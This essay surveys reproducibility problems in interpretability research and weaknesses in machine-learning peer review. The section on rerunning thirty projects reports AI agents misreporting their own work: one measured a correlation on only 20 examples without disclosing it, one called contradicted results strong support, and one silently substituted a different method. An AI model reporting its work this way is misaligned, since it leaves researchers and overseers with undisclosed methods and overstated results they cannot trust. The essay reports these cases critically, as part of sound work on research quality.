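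When the researchers trained another sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the features themselves, it split many of them into parts. A feature for Einstein, for example, could be split into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. A larger dictionary of features is therefore not simply a more complete list of units. They concluded that the right size depends on what the SAE is for, so a paper that presents its features as the model's own units needs evidence beyond having found them.

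Other researchers tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are more useful than simpler tools. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues compared classifiers built on SAE features with ordinary probes on more than 100 datasets. They chose conditions in which SAEs might help, such as scarce data or wrong labels. The SAE classifiers did better on some datasets, but adding them to a set of standard methods brought no consistent improvement. *AxBench* (2025) compared ways of steering a language model towards a concept and found that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, while SAEs did much worse.

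Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) replied to the earlier comparison in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*. Researchers usually choose a feature by the text that activates it, but such a feature may have little effect on what the model writes. When they kept only features with a clear effect on the output, steering improved two- to threefold and became competitive with methods trained on labelled examples. Part of the poor result in the earlier comparison may therefore come from how researchers selected features.

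*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated research system that used an SAE feature to steer Evo 2, a model that generates DNA, toward sequences coding for proteins with more helices, a common structural element. Across 900 sequences, the average predicted helix content was 56.6% with the chosen feature, 43.8% without steering and 43.2% with a randomly selected feature. The random feature is a good control for whether the chosen feature matters, but it doesn't show that an SAE was needed. A simpler method, such as computing a direction from a few labelled examples, might have worked equally well.

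### Claims that held up

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 + 20 should give 7. They claimed that the network treats the numbers as angles and adds them by using trigonometric identities. Its score for a possible answer c roughly follows

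score(c) = sum over several frequencies k of cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

When c is the right answer, a + b − c is 0 or a multiple of 113, so every cosine equals 1. With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high. At k = 14, for example, an answer that is too small by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998. At k = 35 the same answer gets −0.99, so adding the two cosines clearly separates it from the right answer. The claim is unusually testable because it specifies which frequencies the network needs. When the researchers removed those frequencies, the network failed, whereas removing the others did no harm.

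Later researchers found the same algorithm in other networks. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues varied the architecture and showed that some networks learn a different method for modular addition. The original explanation still holds for the kind of network Nanda and colleagues studied, but it would not hold for every network that learns the task.

Attempts to extend the explanation led two peer-reviewed papers to contradictory accounts of the same behaviour, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026). Both papers studied networks that learn to combine elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) concluded that the networks use a generalised form of the modular-addition algorithm, with matrices in place of sines and cosines. Stander and colleagues (2024)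 concluded that the networks sort the rearrangements into sets called cosets and work with those.

A third paper, *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2025), combined the two accounts. According to Lan and colleagues, it showed that both were partly correct but that their methods made the results hard to compare. The researchers also tested their own explanation by using it to prove a minimum accuracy for each trained network without checking every possible input, which works only if the explanation captures enough of what the network does. They could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained on rearrangements of five objects. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The test didn't confirm the new explanation for the remaining networks, though it may still be true of them.

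In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) looked for attention heads that attend to the previous token (a word or word fragment) in four sizes of the Pythia language model, each trained from nine random starting points. Heads that did so strongly appeared at roughly the same stage in all the models, after about 1,000 training steps or 2 billion tokens, but their positions in the network varied considerably. A claim that language models develop such heads would therefore generalise across these models, but a claim about a specific head in a specific layer might not hold after retraining. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so his results don't establish that they perform the same function in every model.

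### Rerunning thirty research projects

These cases don't show how often published results can be reproduced. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) examined more projects in less depth. They built an automated evaluator on Claude Code, an AI coding agent, and used it to inspect and rerun 30 mechanistic interpretability projects. More than 90% had at least one reproducibility failure.

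Only ten of the 30 were human-written research. AI agents produced the other 20, ten by trying to replicate known results, including the algorithm for modular addition, and ten by investigating open questions. The figure therefore reflects AI-generated research as much as the published literature.

The pass rule is also very strict. The evaluator ran three times on each project, and a project passed a check only if it passed in all three runs. Failing any one of about ten reproducibility checks put a project in the 90%. If a project had a 95% chance of passing each check in each run, independently of the others, its chance of passing all ten checks in all three runs would be 0.95³⁰, or 21%. The other 79% of such projects would fail at least one check. Real failures are not independent, but the example shows that the failure rate can be high even when projects nearly always pass each individual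 check.

At least eight of the ten human-written projects had at least one failure. Bai and colleagues don't give a separate figure for these projects, but they report failures in more than 90% of all 30 projects, which means at most two had none. On average, the human-written projects passed 78.9% of all checks, including checks of consistency and generality. The averages for AI agents were slightly lower, at 75.0% for replications and 75.7% for open-ended projects.

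A failure could mean very different things.

| What the evaluator checked | What a failure would suggest about the finding |
|---|---|
| Every block of code runs | Little, since a package or file may be missing |
| No block repeats another's computation | Nothing |
| Someone could rebuild the experiment from the plan and instructions | Readers can't easily check it |
| The rerun gives numbers within 5% of the originals | The size of the effect may be uncertain |
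| The rerun supports the same conclusion | The finding may be false |

Execution errors account for most of the reproducibility failures. One human-written project, on how language models track characters' beliefs, contained a notebook that would not open because its closing brackets were missing. Another, on erasing concepts from a model, lacked the code for some of the experiments in the paper. These problems prevent readers from checking the work, but they are not evidence that the results are wrong.

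A project could fail even when the rerun supported its conclusion more strongly. An AI agent replicating work on how GPT-2 predicts acronyms reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had measured the correlation on only the first 20 examples without disclosing this, which is a real fault in the work.

In another failure, an agent replicating the circuit for indirect object identification wrote that its results "strongly" supported the hypothesis, even though the circuit performed at −4.2% of the model's normal level in the agent's own test. This counts against the agent's report, not against the published circuit, which other researchers had already partly reproduced. Wu and colleagues, for example, found that name order emerges mainly in the attention heads of layer 8, as the original paper had said, but is spread over more than the two most important heads.

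Bai and colleagues also had people apply the same checklists, and they found 87 failures. The evaluator caught 67 of these and flagged 51 that the people had not. The evaluator and the people agreed on more than 80% of individual checks overall, but on only 30% to 40% of checks for redundant code. The three human evaluators were study authors, and only one of them assessed each project. When Bai and colleagues counted a failure only if it occurred in at least two of the three runs, agreement with the human evaluators rose to 89.4% and more checks passed.

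The ten human-written projects are not a random sample. They all had public code, which many papers lack, and seven share a co-author. The study gives good reason to expect problems when rerunning published code, but its results can't be used to estimate how much of the field's code is broken.

### Testing a claim without seeing the paper

Rerunning a team's code may repeat its mistakes. Wang, Fang and colleagues tried a more independent approach in *Mechanist*. They gave three AI systems the claim from each of 16 recent papers on mechanistic interpretability, but not the paper or its code, so the systems had to design their own experiments. Human experts and language models then scored the systems' work on design, execution, analysis and use of data.

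Human evaluators scored the new system between 83% and 92% on these four dimensions, higher than the other two systems. These scores measure how well the AI did the research, not how many of the 16 claims held up. An AI system could score well on analysis even with a result that contradicted the paper, if it offered a plausible explanation for the difference.

The experiment also shows why a failed replication can be hard to interpret. AI Scientist, one of the systems tested, often ran into missing software or unusual file layouts and used up its allotted attempts before completing the experiment. Claude Code, another of the systems, once replaced the steering method an experiment required with a different one. If runs like these had failed to find the reported effect, that would have been weak evidence against the claim.

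### How often anyone checks

Neither these studies nor the surveys by Nauta, Moshkovitz, Suh, Joshi and their colleagues give the share of published interpretability claims that anyone has tried to replicate. The surveys counted what papers reported about their own tests. Lan and colleagues mention Second Look Research, a group that aims to publish open replications of work in this area, and propose a system for recording such results after publication. Calculating that share from a list of replications would also require a list of all the claims that nobody had retested.

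This section covers the saliency, attention, patching and SAE cases because they are well known, so they can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Researchers tend to retest influential methods, and may be more likely to retest a method when they suspect a problem. A surprising failure also attracts more attention than a confirmation. Suppose researchers retested 50 of 1,000 claims and 25 failed. Without knowing how they chose the 50, nobody could tell whether the failure rate among the other 950 was 5% or 60%.

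An estimate would require taking a random sample of claims and running new experiments on those that nobody had retested. The time needed for the first step, rerunning the original code, is fairly predictable. Bai and colleagues' human evaluators spent an average of 3.35 hours on each human-written project, so 200 projects would take about 670 hours. The automated evaluator took around one hour per project. Papers without public code would take longer, and leaving them out would bias the sample towards researchers who had made their work easier to check.

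## How peer review lets untested claims through

The papers in the conference surveys had all passed peer review, in which other researchers read a submission and advise whether to publish it. One explanation for how so many untested claims got through has four premises:

1. Venues do not require researchers to test an explanation.
2. Reviewers judge the text and seldom run the code.
3. New methods earn more credit than checks of existing ones.
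4. Reviewers have too little time to look closely.

All four are at least partly true. The claim that they cause the problem is an inference, because the surveys counted tests in published papers and did not examine the reviews.

### What the venues require

The main venues tell reviewers to compare claims with evidence, but their current rules don't require a test of faithfulness, an intervention or a user study. These rules are in the 2026 NeurIPS paper checklist, the ICML reviewer instructions, the ICLR reviewer guide and the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR).

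| Venue | Main question about claims | What a paper can lack |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | Do the claims match the results, including how far the results generalise? | A "yes" to that question, if the authors justify their "no" |
| ICML | Are the claims well supported, and do the experiments test the hypotheses? | A full evaluation, since a "weak accept" allows for a limited one |
| ICLR | Are the results that support the claims correct and rigorous? | Results that beat existing methods |
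| TMLR | Does accurate and convincing evidence support the claims? | Novelty, or further experiments if the authors reduce the claim instead |

A hypothetical paper introduces a heatmap method, shows six convincing examples and claims that the maps reveal which pixels a classifier relies on. Its authors could honestly complete the NeurIPS checklist without having tested that claim. They answer "yes" to the first question because they believe their claims match their results. Under limitations, they mention that they used only two datasets. They describe their experiments, share their code and give error bars for the classifier's accuracy. Two questions about research on people don't apply to them. If they had run a user study, they would have had to supply the participants' instructions and details of pay and ethics approval. These reasonable requirements add work only for researchers who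 test their explanations on people.

A careful reviewer could still object to the heatmap claim, because ICML tells reviewers to check "whether hypotheses are actually tested by the experiments" and no experiment tested this one. None of these venues tells researchers to measure a classifier's accuracy on data it wasn't trained on, yet reviewers would almost certainly reject a paper that didn't. The general rule works for accuracy because reviewers agree on what counts as evidence, but many may accept a few good examples as evidence for an explanation.

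Reviewers are also limited in what missing tests they can request. ICLR tells them that new experiments should be small and should not significantly change the paper's content. In the 2026 round, authors had 22 days from receiving the reviews to the end of the discussion. That is plenty of time to reset a network's weights and redraw the heatmaps, but rarely enough to design a user study, get ethics approval and recruit participants.

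### Reading the paper without running the code

At NeurIPS (2026), reviewers don't have to read the supplementary material or run the code. Bai and colleagues write that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code. They offer this as background rather than a finding, but it is plausible.

Their experiments do show how much a reader can miss without the code. Their automated evaluator agreed with human evaluators on more than 80% of checks, but on only about 45% when it couldn't see the code or couldn't run it. The restricted versions tended to mark too many checks as failed, so a reviewer who sees only the text won't necessarily be lenient.

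A reviewer can see that a paper has no faithfulness test without running any code. Running the code helps when a paper reports a test that doesn't work as described, so reviewers' not running code explains unsound tests better than missing ones. The rule that reviewers don't have to read supplementary material may matter more. NeurIPS limits the main text to nine pages, and authors often move their control experiments to an appendix, so a reviewer who reads only the main text has to take those experiments on trust.

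### Credit for new methods

Researchers respond to what gets published. Of the recent papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, 77% had a new method as their main contribution. This fits the idea that novelty earns more credit than checking, though researchers may just prefer inventing methods to testing them.

ICML and NeurIPS both tell reviewers that originality doesn't require a new method and that insights from evaluating existing methods are equally valuable. But reviewers at both conferences score originality separately, and a study that confirms a published claim is likely to score badly on it.

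TMLR offers a way to test this premise, because it tells reviewers not to reject work for lacking novelty. If the reward for novelty were the main cause of untested claims, interpretability papers in TMLR should report tests more often than papers at the conferences. Moshkovitz and colleagues didn't include TMLR in their survey. Any comparison would have to account for the fact that TMLR may attract researchers who already care more about evidence.

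### More submissions and more reviewers

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 1,420 in 2013 to 21,575 in 2025, according to Bai and colleagues. ICLR received 19,809 submissions for 2026 and accepted 5,343, according to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 Venue Overview*.

These figures don't show that each reviewer has more to do, because the number of reviewers has grown too. NeurIPS had 1,678 submissions and 1,474 reviewers in 2014, and 9,122 submissions and more than 8,000 reviewers in 2021. That is about 1.1 submissions per reviewer in both years. (Each reviewer handles several papers because each paper gets at least three reviews.)

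Reviewers may be less experienced than they used to be. Su and Su say in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews* that the pool of high-quality reviewers has grown much more slowly than the number of submissions. ICML now requires each paper to nominate a qualified reviewer, so the number of reviewers keeps up with submissions, but an interpretability paper may still get a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. Someone new to the field may not know that a probe shows only correlation, or that a heatmap can highlight a tumour even when the network's predictions are no better than chance.

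Evidence on rushed reviewing is limited. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, found signs that reviews submitted after the deadline in 2014 were shorter, gave higher scores and expressed less confidence. If haste caused the higher scores, rushed reviewers may also let more untested claims through, but reviewers who miss deadlines may differ from others in other ways.

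Thorough checking would take more time than reviewers now have. Bai and colleagues' human evaluators spent an average of 2.2 hours on each project. At that rate, a reviewer with four papers would need almost nine more hours. Some reviewers already use a language model to do the job. ICLR (2026) required people to disclose such use and enforced the rule largely by flagging reviews that a model had probably written.

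### The NeurIPS consistency experiments

In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS measured how much a paper's acceptance depends on who reviews it. The organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two independent committees and compared their decisions. Cortes and Lawrence ran the first experiment, and Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report the second in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*.

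| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers that only one committee accepted | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Share expected if committees had accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |

The chance figure for 2021 assumes that two committees each accept papers at random at the average rate of 22.7%. They would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, of papers. The actual committees disagreed less often, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different if other reviewers had repeated the process.

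The 2021 figure slightly overstates how often the committees agreed, because it counts 118 papers that authors withdrew after seeing the reviews as agreements. Without these papers, the committees disagreed on 27% of submissions. Still, the two experiments don't show that decisions became more arbitrary as the conference grew, which is further reason to doubt that rising submissions alone explain the untested claims.

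Neither experiment recorded whether a committee noticed a missing test, and both covered machine learning as a whole rather than interpretability alone. When the 2021 organisers asked committee members about the split decisions, the members called the paper borderline in 48% of the responses. In some other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method. A bad paper can therefore be accepted because of which reviewers it happened to get.

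NeurIPS accepted any paper that either committee had accepted, unless the other had found a "fatal flaw", and it rejected only four papers for that reason. It reserved the term for problems such as an error in a major result that the authors couldn't easily fix, so a missing faithfulness test would seldom qualify.

If reviewers share a low standard, review can become more consistent while catching fewer untested claims, so inconsistency may also be the wrong thing to worry about. Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Suppose each committee has three independent reviewers, and each reviewer has a 30% chance of objecting to an untested explanation. At least one reviewer on a committee would object to 66% of such papers, and two committees would agree about whether to object 55% of the time. If each reviewer's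 chance were only 5%, a committee would object to 14% of the papers, but the two committees would agree 76% of the time, mostly because neither had objected.

A paper rejected by one strict committee may still be published elsewhere. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that more than a third of the papers NeurIPS rejected in 2014 later appeared at other high-quality venues.

### Whether reviewers ask for tests

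The most direct evidence would come from peer reviews, many of which are public. A study would have to record how often reviewers ask for a faithfulness test, an intervention or a user study, and whether those requests change the decision. None of the surveys of interpretability papers did this, so it is still an inference that reviewing norms let untested claims through.

James and colleagues cite a 2023 analysis of machine learning papers in general, in which even highly rated papers often received requests for more experiments. Reviewers evidently do ask for evidence, but they don't have to make it a condition of acceptance.

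James and colleagues had language models score claims for overstatement, first from the paper alone and then with a peer review added. Adding the review raised the score by an average of only 0.028 on a scale from 0 to 1, with 51.0% of scores rising and 32.6% falling. Judging by these scores, the reviews contained some criticism of overstated claims, but it rarely changed a score by much.

Coders would do well to start with the 617 papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed, which would provide more than 1,800 reviews at three or more per paper. Those papers were all accepted, so the coders would also need rejected papers to learn whether a missing test ever led to a rejection. They would have to allow for reviewers who ask for tests because they already dislike a paper.

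In 2025, ICML's review form had a separate question about whether clear and convincing evidence supported the claims and, if not, which claims were problematic. The 2026 form covers this under soundness, along with several other questions. The change offers another way to test whether a specific question prompts reviewers to look for unsupported claims. If it does, they should have mentioned such claims less often in 2026.

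### Other explanations

Researchers may leave out tests for reasons unrelated to reviewers. User studies are slow and expensive, which helps explain why only 11% of the recent conference papers had one. Time and expense are a much weaker excuse for the 44% of those papers that did not report faithfulness tests. A deletion test or a check with random weights needs no participants and usually little computing time.

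Researchers also lack an agreed metric for testing interpretability claims. They can choose from dozens, and the choice can change which method looks best. This makes it hard for a reviewer to insist on a particular test, which probably explains why reviewers accept weak ones. But a reviewer can still ask for some test without specifying which, so the lack of an agreed metric doesn't explain why reviewers would accept papers with no test.

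The field's youth is a better excuse for untested claims about some methods than about others. Sparse autoencoders became common only recently, but since 2018 researchers have had a sanity check for heatmaps that takes little compute. Lan and colleagues think it was good for mechanistic interpretability to begin without fixed standards, because nobody yet knew which experimental practices were sound, but they argue that researchers now have enough experience to start setting some.

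Medical research suggests that the conference system is only part of the explanation. Researchers who apply AI to medical scans publish mostly in journals, which have no single annual deadline and less reason to reward new algorithms. Yet tests of faithfulness seem to be even rarer in cancer and dental imaging than at the conferences. Unlike conference workloads, a shared belief that a sensible-looking heatmap is enough evidence would explain why these tests are rare in both literatures.

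### Exploratory papers

Some researchers would defend the untested claims by arguing that a conference paper is an early report and that requiring full validation would suppress new ideas. NeurIPS partly accepts this argument, and in 2026 it let authors label a paper "Concept & Feasibility" if the idea's scope goes "beyond what can be validated in a single paper".

NeurIPS still requires strong support for the claims in papers with that label, and says that ideas with only partial support belong in workshops. Its checklist allows authors to mention goals they haven't reached, as long as they make that clear.

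The defence works for untested ideas that researchers describe as untested. The invented heatmap paper could include the sentence, "The maps often highlight the object, but we have not tested whether the classifier relies on the highlighted pixels." Adding it would require no experiments. TMLR explicitly offers authors this option when a claim goes beyond its evidence. The defence doesn't cover an abstract that says the maps reveal what the classifier relies on.

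### A rule for disclosing assumptions

Lin and Liu want NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML and similar venues to add five requirements to their submission checklists:

1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies the effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons and evidence for each.
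4. For each core assumption, report a test that could refute it, report a sensitivity analysis, or state what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

The paper on the GPT-2 circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John would have had to state the assumptions behind activation patching. Lin and Liu say two of these would need testing: that the circuit is complete and that patching opens no dormant route. A reviewer could then have asked about dormant routes before publication, instead of leaving later researchers to find the problem.

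A paper could meet the fourth requirement without running any test. Lin and Liu say at the start of their paper that authors must "test or stress" at least one core assumption, but their detailed rule lets authors instead state what would count against that assumption. The rule also applies only to causal claims, so it would not affect a paper that claims its explanations help doctors.

Lin and Liu don't report any trial of the rule, and the 2026 documents from the three conferences don't contain it. The closest thing is the limitations question on the NeurIPS checklist, which encourages authors to point out strong assumptions and say how robust their results are if those assumptions fail. Lin and Liu acknowledge that authors might fill the new section with boilerplate, and want guidance that helps reviewers recognise it. This could be difficult, since their own coders often disagreed about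 whether a paper had partly disclosed its assumptions.

### Checklists

Checklists are the remedy venues have tried. NeurIPS (2021) introduced its checklist after consulting dozens of researchers, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions to language processing conferences, based much of its own checklist on the NeurIPS one.

The evidence that checklists change practice is limited. James and colleagues state that checklists have improved the quality of research, citing a 2021 paper by Pineau and colleagues, but add that reviewers still have to verify that the evidence supports the claims. Reviewers can easily check whether authors have shared their code, but they need judgement to decide whether an experiment supports a claim about a model's reasoning.

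The surveys suggest that a general checklist question about claims isn't enough. Moshkovitz and colleagues studied only meetings held after NeurIPS introduced its checklist, and at least 37% of the explainability papers at each meeting, including NeurIPS, reported no faithfulness test. This doesn't prove that the checklist had no effect, because even fewer papers might have reported a test without it.

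A more specific checklist question may not be enough either. CLAIM, the medical imaging checklist, includes an item on how researchers validated their explanations, and at least half of the studies assessed against it didn't report this. Some of the studies predate the checklist, and a checklist has little effect where nobody enforces it. NeurIPS rejects papers that leave out its checklist but generally accepts "no" as an answer. A stronger checklist would combine CLAIM's specific item with a rule that authors who answer "no" must weaken the claim in their abstract.

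Adding a checkbox for untested explanations to the review form could produce very uneven results. In the 2021 experiment, Beygelzimer and colleagues found that one committee flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Reviewers were unsure what to flag, and without worked examples they would probably be just as unsure which explanations to flag as untested.

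### Review after publication

Lan and colleagues propose that researchers continue to review papers after publication. People would post replications, negative results and criticisms on a shared platform, and trace which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Practices that proved useful, such as running a method on a random model to check that its results get worse, would become guidelines.

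People already do much of this informally, but their comments are scattered across forums, social media and private messages, where they are easy to lose. Lan and colleagues name several related projects, including Second Look Research's replications and ARBOR, a site where researchers share partial results and look for collaborators. Lan and colleagues' combined platform is still a proposal. They say nobody should adopt or trust an audit system until people have tested and refined it in practice, and they worry that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is.

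Continuous review would suit claims whose problems appear only later, like those about patched directions. It can't stop an untested claim from being published, and it relies on volunteers to check work for little credit. Famous claims would probably still be the ones that get checked, as they are now.

### A track for refutations

In 2025, Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that machine learning conferences set up a track for refutations and critiques of earlier papers. This would give researchers a publication in return for checking someone else's claim.

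NeurIPS has since taken a smaller step in this direction. For 2026, authors could label a submission "Negative Results". The result had to be surprising and important, and authors had to analyze it in depth, not just report that an experiment failed. A paper showing that a popular heatmap method ignores the network's weights could qualify. A plain report that a lesser-known circuit didn't replicate probably wouldn't, and neither would a successful replication of any kind.

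TMLR is more open to such work and can accept a reproducibility report that systematically studies how robust a published method is and draws useful lessons, even if the method isn't new. In October 2025, TMLR also joined a scheme that lets journal papers appear at NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. This gives researchers who check claims a route to those conferences, but there is no evidence yet that it has led more researchers to check claims.

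Conferences already run randomised experiments on their own reviewing, so they could test which of these measures work. For 2026, NeurIPS planned one in which each reviewer may use a language model on some papers but not on others. NeurIPS could also add the question "Which experiment could have shown that this explanation is wrong?" to the review form for a random half of the interpretability submissions. Moshkovitz and colleagues found about 100 accepted explainability papers per meeting, which implies about 400 submissions if one in four is accepted. With 200 papers in each group, the organisers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about 14 percentage points in the share of papers for which a reviewer asks for a test.
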